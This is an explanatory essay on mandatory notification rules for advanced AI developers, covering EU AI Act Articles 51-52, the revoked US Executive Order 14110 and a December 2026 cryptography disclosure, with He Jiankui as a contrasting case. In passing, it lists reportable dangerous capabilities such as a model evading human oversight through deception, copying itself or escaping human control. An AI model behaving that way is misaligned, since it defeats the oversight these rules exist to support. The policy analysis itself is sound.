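# Mandatory Notification of Advanced AI Models: Can Compelled Disclosure Replace Voluntary Publicity?

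## How does a duty to notify differ from an announcement?

Mandatory notification rules require the developer of an advanced AI system to tell a named authority, by a deadline, that the system exists or that a defined event has happened. The European Union has such a duty in its AI Act, the United States had one under Executive Order 14110 until January 2025, and California's SB 53 combines public reporting with confidential reports to a state office. These rules are recent and cover few companies. Where they don't apply, a government that wants to know what the newest systems can do depends largely on developers choosing to disclose this publicly.

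People can be surprisingly candid in such announcements, and occasionally reveal an offence of their own. A well-known example comes from biology.

### He Jiankui and the gene-edited twins

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He and two colleagues worked on editing the genes of human embryos from 2016. In 2017 he began recruiting couples in which the father had HIV. He set out to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, in their embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to infection. One of the women secretly gave birth to twin girls in October 2018.

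He Jiankui meant to reveal the births at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, which opened on 27 November. Antonio Regalado, an editor at MIT Technology Review, had found He's trial applications in the Chinese clinical trials registry, and he published the story first, on 25 November. He Jiankui responded the same day with five YouTube videos. On 28 November he spoke at the summit and mentioned a second pregnancy, and the next day the Chinese authorities suspended his research. On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen found him guilty of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $434,000.

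The authorities seem to have known very little before the story broke. The university said that He had been on unpaid leave since February 2018, had worked off campus and had never reported the project. The National Health Commission ordered an investigation only after the news was out. According to the court, He had deliberately concealed information, used forgery to evade regulations and sent other people to medical examinations in place of the parents. But a journalist could find the registry entry, and there is no sign that any official had acted on it. Reporters also later uncovered documents suggesting that government money may have paid for part of the work. If so, some office held paperwork about He, whether or not it understood his purpose.

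A *self-revealing breach* is a violation that becomes known because the violator publicises it. He Jiankui's is nearly a pure case, since he had always intended to make it public and Regalado revealed it only a few days before he would have. The court attributed his conduct to the pursuit of fame and profit, and someone who breaks a rule for fame must eventually publicise it. Most rule-breakers have no such reason to disclose what they did. Even He Jiankui's openness had limits. He had told the summit about the second pregnancy, but confirmation that a third child had been born came from the court's verdict.

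### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The AI case to compare with this one involved no known offence, and describing it requires a few terms. A *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers, typically billions of them, that nobody writes by hand. *Training* is the process that sets those numbers. The computer runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. *Training computation* is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators use it as a rough proxy for how capable a model is likely to be. A machine doing 10^15 steps a second would take about 317 years to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand such machines would take a little under twelve days. *Release* is the point at which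 a developer lets outsiders use the model, either through the developer's own servers or by publishing the numbers for anyone to download. Before release it is an *internal model*, which the developer can already test and use.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with its rival OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps passwords, payments and messages private on the internet. The companies said the flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods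 and the exact dates of discovery.

By then the government had already commented. On 2 December the NSA, the US codemaking and codebreaking agency, and two other federal cyber offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Paoletto noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which systems the discoveries affected.

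Outsiders struggled to reconcile an urgent message with a reassuring one. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) described cryptocurrencies plunging and cybersecurity stocks soaring while even specialists could not judge how serious the threat was. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) complained that the public had to work from "breadcrumbs". NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptographic standards, had issued one statement without technical details and had not linked to it from its home page. As Soghoian understood it, the people who knew more had promised secrecy.

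It seems that no federal law obliged the companies to tell the government. Less than three months earlier, Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, had found no federal law aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI, and no reporting system that generally requires them to disclose dangerous behaviour when they discover it. They wrote that a company that finds something alarming in testing may have no clear obligation to make it public unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a reporting rule for its industry. A flaw in widely used mathematics is none of these. SB 53 and the AI Act do place duties on large developers, but they require reports mainly because of a model's size or a harmful incident, and a discovery made during testing does not clearly meet either condition.

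The NSA and its partner agencies praised an "unprecedented level of partnership and collaboration" with AI companies. According to Caputo and colleagues, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, as they had committed to do in the White House Accord. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed this set of voluntary commitments on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes an executive order under which government testing of models before release also depends on developers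 volunteering them.

So the companies decided whether to speak, whom to tell first, how long to wait and which facts to leave out, with the government advising on some of this. Anthropic's record from the same year shows how far such choices can vary. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) named the algorithms and described the attacks, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. On 30 November the company published research on lattice cryptography, including a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. In its announcement five days later, it named nothing. The difference was sensible, since the July attacks affected no system in use and the December weaknesses concern deployed cryptography, but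 it rested on the judgement of the company and the officials it consulted. Another developer might have posted the attack online or told nobody.

A legal duty to notify would not necessarily have prevented the confusion of that week. A statute could have sent the same report to the same agencies under the same secrecy, and the public would have known no more. But it would have given the agencies a date for judging whether a company had reported "promptly", and some assurance that each company had reported everything required. It would also have bound any other American developer that had reached the same result and said nothing. Under voluntary disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether any such developer exists.

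The central question about notification is what an authority learns from a duty to notify that it would not have learned from publicity. It might hear of things that no one would have announced, hear of others earlier, or get details that a developer would rather omit. It might also learn nothing new, if the developers who file are the ones who would have made announcements anyway.

### The five parts of a notification duty

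A duty to notify takes away some of the speaker's choices, and how many depends on how legislators draft it. Any such duty consists of a trigger, a deadline with required content, a recipient, a check and a penalty. An example from outside AI is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that requires publicly traded companies to disclose certain cybersecurity incidents.

The *trigger* is the event that brings the duty into force. Under the SEC rule, as Merken and Scarcella describe it, the trigger is the company's own determination that an incident is material to investors. A break-in alone does not bring the duty into force, so the company has some control over whether it must disclose. A numerical trigger, such as an amount of training computation, leaves less room for judgement, but the number may be only loosely related to danger.

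The *deadline and content* requirements set when the notice is due and what it must include. The SEC allows four business days and asks for the nature, scope and timing of the incident, along with its likely effect on the company's finances. A filer with only a few days to report will often not know much yet, so a drafter who wants a fuller account has to allow more time or require a second report.

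The *recipient* is whoever gets the notice. SEC disclosures are meant for investors but in practice go to everybody, while a notice about an AI model may go to a single office that keeps it confidential. For the December weaknesses, the choice of recipient would have mattered more than any other choice, because a detailed public filing would have shown attackers where to look, and a filing to an office without cryptographers might have achieved nothing.

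The *check* is how the recipient finds out whether a notice is true and whether anyone who should have filed one did not. A missing notice is harder to detect than a false one, because an inspector can examine a false notice, as eventually happened with He's forged papers, but needs some other source of information to discover a missing one, such as a leak, a rival, or a journalist reading a registry. Treaties that require states to declare their weapons and facilities face the same difficulty.

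The *penalty* is what happens to those who file late, file falsely or never file. Without one, a duty becomes more like a promise. By comparison, Duball reports that the White House Accord provides for independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress on internal controls. An auditor might well discover that a company had broken its word, but the White House has announced no consequence for doing so.

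Of these parts, the December disclosure had a recipient and some content. The trigger was the companies' own decision that the findings were worth reporting, and they set their own deadline. They have not disclosed when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell whether they took two days or two months to report them.

### Four kinds of disclosure rule

People use "disclosure" for several legal arrangements with different functions. One is notification, which means telling a particular authority that something exists or is about to happen, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The AI Act imposes this kind of duty for large models. The developer sends the notice and continues its work, and the authority gets a chance to look before any damage occurs.

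A duty to publish requires disclosure to the general public. According to Merken and Scarcella, California requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone develop a biological weapon. Publication brings in readers no agency could afford to hire, including academics, journalists and competitors. It is much better suited to policies and risk assessments than to a working attack on encryption.

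Incident reporting is triggered by a harmful or dangerous event. All 50 US states have such laws for breaches of personal data, which require companies to notify the people affected and sometimes a regulator. The SEC rule is also an incident rule, but it requires public disclosure, so the categories can overlap. These rules are a weak source of warning because they apply only after an event. The developers who found the cryptographic flaws had suffered no breach and, as far as anyone has said, caused no harm, so the government would have learned nothing from them under a rule triggered by harm. Some legislators want companies to report earlier. A bill in Congress would require them to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, whether or not damage follows.

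Permission is the most demanding arrangement because the developer has to wait for approval. Ethics review of medical experiments works this way, and in principle it should have stopped He Jiankui before the first embryo transfer, but he and his collaborators forged the review documents. A permission rule therefore needs verification at least as much as a notification rule does. It also takes more work to run, since officials must decide on every application, including the harmless ones. Under a notification rule, officials don't have to make those decisions, but they also have no veto, so they need some other legal power if they want to stop the work after receiving an alarming notice.

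## What must a developer tell the European Commission, and when?

Article 51 of the AI Act defines which models are subject to the notification duty, and Article 52 sets out the procedure. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. The Act calls such a developer a *provider*, meaning anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A company in California or China is a provider if it supplies its model in the EU, and it must appoint a representative there before doing so.

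Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duty began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Which models require a notice

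A *general-purpose* model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computation its training took.

A developer must notify the Commission only about *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which are a minority of general-purpose models. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on them. That impact can come from the number of people the models reach or from the harm they could do to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

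Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The test is relative, and the Commission expects the bar to rise as models improve. It is also hard to apply in advance, since nobody can measure what an untrained model can do. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission can change this number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

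The Commission interprets the duty to notify more narrowly than the law's wording suggests. Article 52 requires a notice when a model meets the capability condition, which doesn't mention computation. Read literally, a provider would have to report even a modestly sized model if it found the model to be as good as the best in the world. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, the only triggers in its guidelines are computational, namely training a model past 10^25 FLOP or modifying someone else's advanced model so heavily that the modifier becomes a provider itself. The Commission also says in an FAQ that it does not expect notices for models below the threshold. This approach is easier to administer, because a company can count operations more reliably than it can rank its model against its rivals'. But an efficient developer could reach the frontier without having to tell the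 Commission.

### When the two weeks begin

A provider must notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks at the latest. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met", and a company nearly always knows this in advance.

Recital 112 explains that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, so a provider can know before training ends whether its model will pass the threshold. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but create no duties.) The European Commission goes further in its guidelines. Because this planning comes before the *large pre-training run*, the main run on a large body of data that builds a model's general abilities, it says providers should estimate the total computation before they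 start that run. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify. If it is below, they should monitor their actual and expected use of computation throughout training and after release, and notify if the total is going to pass 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 6.9 × 10^23 a day. The whole run will take about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and will pass 10^25 on the fifteenth day.

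| Date in 2027 | Event | Effect under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company reserves the chips and estimates 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | The two weeks begin |
| 15 March | Two weeks have passed since the estimate | Last day for the notice |
| 5 April | Pre-training starts | No approval needed |
| 19 April | The total passes 10^25 FLOP | The model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and further duties begin |
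| 3 July | Pre-training ends | No new notice |
| 4 October | The company launches the model in Europe | The public may hear of it for the first time |

The Commission would know about this model three weeks before training started and 29 weeks before the launch. The company could delay the notice a little by waiting until 4 April, the day before training started, to make its estimate, but the notice would then be due on 18 April, still a day before the total passed the threshold.

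A smaller project can also become notifiable partway through. If the company had planned to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then decided on 1 June to add training that would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 June, even if the extra training did not start until the autumn.

A provider could dispute the early deadline by arguing that companies sometimes cut runs short or abandon them, so it doesn't *know* its model will pass the threshold until the run is well under way. Under the guidelines, however, a notice may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold. The Court of Justice might read "known" more strictly, though recital 112 supports the Commission's reading. The difference seems to matter little in practice, because even if the two weeks ran only from the crossing on 19 April, the notice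 would be due on 3 May, 22 weeks before the launch.

Whether the company means to release the model at all probably matters more. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duty as covering models that providers are going to place on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

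### What the notice contains

Under Article 52, a provider must submit the information needed to show that its model meets the requirement. For a model above the threshold, the European Commission asks in particular for the provider's estimate of the computation, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations. The company in the example would report 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and explain its assumptions about the chips. It would file through EU SEND, the secure platform specified in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

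That is very little information. The provider doesn't have to describe the model's capabilities, which it can only forecast at this stage, or its planned safeguards. Article 52 also doesn't require a second notice if testing later reveals something like the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. At most, the Commission would have learned from the first notice, months earlier, that a large model was coming and which company to question about it.

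One notice can also cover several products. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. It chose this interpretation for legal certainty, because developers change their models constantly and nobody has found a good boundary between an update and a new model. A provider could therefore announce several "new models" in a year and owe the Commission one notice, or none if it had already filed for the original run.

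Another company that modifies the model may have to file separately. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are that large now.

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

Article 52(2) allows a provider to contest the presumption in its notice by showing that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. The burden is on the provider, and the European Commission has set a demanding standard by requiring arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

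A provider contesting its classification would most obviously argue that its model is not among the most capable. Because the test compares the model with the leading ones, a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP has a better case when those were trained with many times as much compute. The Commission has said it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. It expects the provider to submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, number of parameters, training methods and tools the model will use. A provider that contests its classification therefore tells the Commission much more than one that accepts it.

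The Commission regards safety measures such as filters and access controls as ways of managing a systemic risk that the model still poses, so they are not a valid ground for a provider to argue that its model is harmless.

When a provider contests, its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must then notify again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A provider that made its arguments before training may have to do this, because a model can perform better than its developer forecast.

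### Designation, with or without a notice

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risks, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It applies criteria in an annex to the Act, including how autonomously the model can act and what tools it can use. This power covers models below the computing threshold, so the Commission could designate a model from the efficient developer that has no duty to notify. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation.

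A provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation no sooner than six months after the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model presenting systemic risks, Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate the model once it "becomes aware" of it. The article doesn't restrict how the Commission becomes aware, so the developer's own announcement would be enough.

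That makes publicity risky for a provider that hasn't notified the Commission. Suppose the company in the example filed nothing, then launched its model in October with a blog post advertising 20,000 chips and better scores than any competitor. The post would show that the model existed and that its capabilities matched the best, and anyone who knew roughly how long the training took could estimate the computation used. A company that wants customers has to publish something like this, so it would be very hard to sell a leading model across Europe while hiding it from the Commission. The launch would reveal the breach, much as He Jiankui's videos revealed his.

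Failing to notify would not have postponed the company's other duties. The European Commission holds that when it designates a model because the provider failed to notify, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission had designated the model in the week of its launch, the duties would have applied from 19 April, more than five months earlier, and the Commission could also have fined the company for not notifying. A provider whose model is designated under Article 52(4) can request reassessment after six months, but Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model is designated because it failed to notify.

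Publicity helps the Commission less when the announcement is vague or late. A developer can describe a model's abilities without disclosing how much computation went into it, and the Commission would then have to request the figure. If the Commission first learned of the model at launch, it would also have lost the months of warning that the early deadline is meant to provide. If the developer neither files nor publishes, the Commission depends on someone else to inform it. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with providers. Companies that build products on general-purpose models have a separate channel, but the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits it to breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so they cannot use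 it to report a missing notice under Article 52. These companies would rarely know about a model before its release anyway.

### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first version.

The Commission does not appear to have published the list. Its page on Article 52, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, links to the guidelines but not to a list. Its pages on notification and on the start of enforcement mention neither a published list nor any designated model. The Commission may still have received many notices, since it does not need to designate a model when the provider files as required, but there seems to be no public count.

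The list would let outsiders check on providers. A researcher who noticed a leading model on sale in Europe but missing from the list could ask the Commission why, and a competitor would have a strong incentive to ask. Without the list, the public can't tell whether a provider filed on time or never filed.

### Duties, confidentiality and fines

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Those exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure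 against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed. Those that haven't signed must explain their own methods and may face more requests for information.

The notice is confidential. The Commission has undertaken to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and public security in the information it collects, as Article 78 requires. This gives providers one less reason to hesitate, because a notice filed before training would otherwise reveal their plans to competitors. The public learns nothing from the notices until the list appears.

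Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so the European Commission accepts that a model released now may still fall within this transition, and that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether it does. Providers with a model in training or awaiting release on 2 August 2025 had no grace period, and the Commission expected them to notify by 16 August 2025. It was willing to be patient about the more complex duties, but it described notification as straightforward and wanted it without further delay.

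The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover below €500 million therefore risks up to €15 million, and one with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million. The Commission may treat commitments under the code of practice as a mitigating factor. It has had the power to fine only since 2 August 2026, so in the duty's first year a provider that ignored it was breaking the law without risking an immediate penalty.

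### Enforcement since August 2026

During that year the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a provider's practices with the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue. If they aren't enough, the AI Office can request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines, or request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

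The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler wrote that the letters were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler inferred from the letters that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

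Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. Others had received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

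Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv gives the same figure, but for companies asked about copyright, so the number asked about safety may be smaller.

The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Companies have to answer them. If a company doesn't, the Commission can issue a second request and fine the company for ignoring that one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that inaccurate answers may also lead to fines. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

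None of the questions reported so far concerns a missing notice, and the Commission doesn't seem to have fined anyone for failing to file one. Perhaps every provider that should have filed has done so, which is plausible because the leading companies are few and well known, and many talk regularly to the AI Office. But the Commission may also have had no way to find missing notices. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell. The letter argues that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations, including their figures for computation.

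This criticism applies especially to Article 52, because the provider chooses how to estimate its compute, makes the estimate and decides from the result whether to notify the Commission. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a provider could estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, use 1.1 × 10^25, and never send a notice.

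## What did US Executive Order 14110 require companies to report, and what replaced it?

The US notification duty came well before the EU's took effect and was much more demanding. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring AI developers to report their training plans, security and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine. Federal policy has since relied on voluntary disclosure, though several bills would make reporting mandatory again.

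### What section 4.2 covered

The order required reports from any company developing a *dual-use foundation model* or showing an intent to develop one. It defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. Examples of such tasks are helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users from the dangerous capabilities.

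The order (Federal Register, 2023) required these companies to report their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and who held the model's *weights* (the numbers set during training), and what physical and digital security protected the weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so this information showed the government what protected the model from theft.

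The third subject was *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. NIST was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run relating to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 didn't require anyone to run the tests, so how much a developer had to report depended on how much it chose to test.

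The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The owner of a cluster is often not the company training a model on it, so Commerce could have compared the owners' reports with the developers' and asked about any large site where no developer had reported training.

The order set interim thresholds and let the Secretary of Commerce replace them. Commerce proposed some changes in September 2024:

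| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Unchanged |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | In a single data centre, with connections above 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second | Connections above 300 Gbit/s and a maximum above 10^20, with no single-site condition |

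A cluster running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, and at 40% of it the same run would take 29 days. The thresholds for models and clusters therefore apply to projects of roughly the same size. The hypothetical company described earlier, which planned to use 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have had to notify the European Commission but not the US government.

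Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose regulations for American cloud companies. These would have required the companies to identify any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to report the training run. Because the report would come from the cloud company, it could reveal a project that the developer had kept quiet. Article 52 of the AI Act has no equivalent requirement.

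### The Defense Production Act

Biden needed a statute that already allowed the government to demand this information, and chose the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950. The Act is best known for letting presidents direct industrial production, but section 705 also lets them require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regularly uses this power to survey industries.

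The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing what it collects unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. A developer could therefore report its plans without showing them to competitors, but the public would not have had a list like the one the AI Act promises. Under section 705, someone who wilfully refuses to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company that spends billions on computing, though the prison term might concern its executives more.

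BIS gave its reasons for using the Act in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models, so the government needs to know which American companies can build the most advanced ones, whether the models are reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. BIS also justified asking for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities by saying that industry must prepare for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

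Critics thought this stretched the law. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that the Act defines "national defense" narrowly and that earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply and production problems. On this view, Biden was using the Act to regulate an industry, which Congress had not authorised.

The objection seems weaker against a single survey than against permanent reporting, because the Act names industry studies and a questionnaire about capabilities is close to one. A model's ability to copy itself is somewhat relevant to whether the Pentagon can safely buy it, but requiring answers every quarter with no end date is close to supervision. No court appears to have settled the point before the order was revoked.

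### The survey and the proposed rule

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The survey covered the subjects in section 4.2. BIS does not appear to have named the companies or said how many there were, and their answers are confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the government learned anything the companies had not already announced.

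A survey also reaches only companies that an agency has already identified. The rule proposed on 11 September 2024 would have required developers to identify themselves. It would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report it, even if it sold the model to Americans. The EU's duty, by contrast, depends on where a model is sold.

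Anyone covered would have had to email BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October to report any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have had to cover the subjects in the order, along with other information about safety, reliability or "risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". A company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one.

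Suppose a company planned to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 5 April 2027. If it had decided on the run by 15 January, it would have notified BIS that day, 80 days before training began. If it had decided on 1 March, its notice to BIS would have been due on 15 April, ten days after training began, while the European Commission would have expected notice by 15 March. If BIS had sent its questions on 22 April, the answers would have been due on 22 May.

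The American notice could therefore have come later than the European one, but it would have led to a much fuller account. It might even have covered something like the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. Although a mathematical flaw isn't quite a software vulnerability, BIS could have asked every developer above the threshold whether testing had revealed any national security risk. Companies would have had to answer truthfully, but they would have had no duty to raise the matter before BIS asked.

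Under the rule, a company that had filed a notice and had no further activity above the thresholds would also have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. BIS would therefore have noticed if a company filed once and then stopped, but not if it had never filed.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected answering to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. The range started at zero because the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" in 2024, so BIS was writing the rule mainly for future models.

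It invited public comments until 11 October 2024, particularly on whether quarterly reports were the right frequency, where to set the thresholds, and how to collect and store the data. Storage was an awkward question because the companies' reports would have put the locations, plans and security measures of the country's leading AI developers in one government office, making it an obvious target for foreign spies.

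### How the duty ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. BIS had not issued a final rule by then. In a later order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

A president can create a reporting duty like this one quickly. BIS had its survey out within 88 days of the order, while Congress has still not passed a comparable law after three years. But the next president could also end the duty quickly, with a signature and no vote in Congress.

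A final rule might have lasted somewhat longer. The proposal cited the Defense Production Act and an older executive order as authority, as well as Biden's, so Commerce would probably have needed another rulemaking to repeal the rule. But the detailed reports depended on BIS sending out questions, and an administration that disliked the rule could have sent none. The Defense Production Act itself was unaffected, so a future president could try the same approach, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act and the courts accept this use of it.

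### Voluntary access since 2025

Under a voluntary part of the Biden administration's policy, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these agreements did not include every leading developer or provide for public access to the results.

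The Trump administration's first concern was the states, some of which had begun to write their own disclosure laws. Its order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The administration was thus willing to consider compulsory disclosure, provided there was a single national rule. But the commission's powers come from communications statutes, so such a standard would probably face the same objection critics raised to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act.

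Congress can override state law, which is called *preemption*, far more securely than an agency can. In March 2026 the White House published a framework urging Congress to do so. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws, including those on fraud and child protection.

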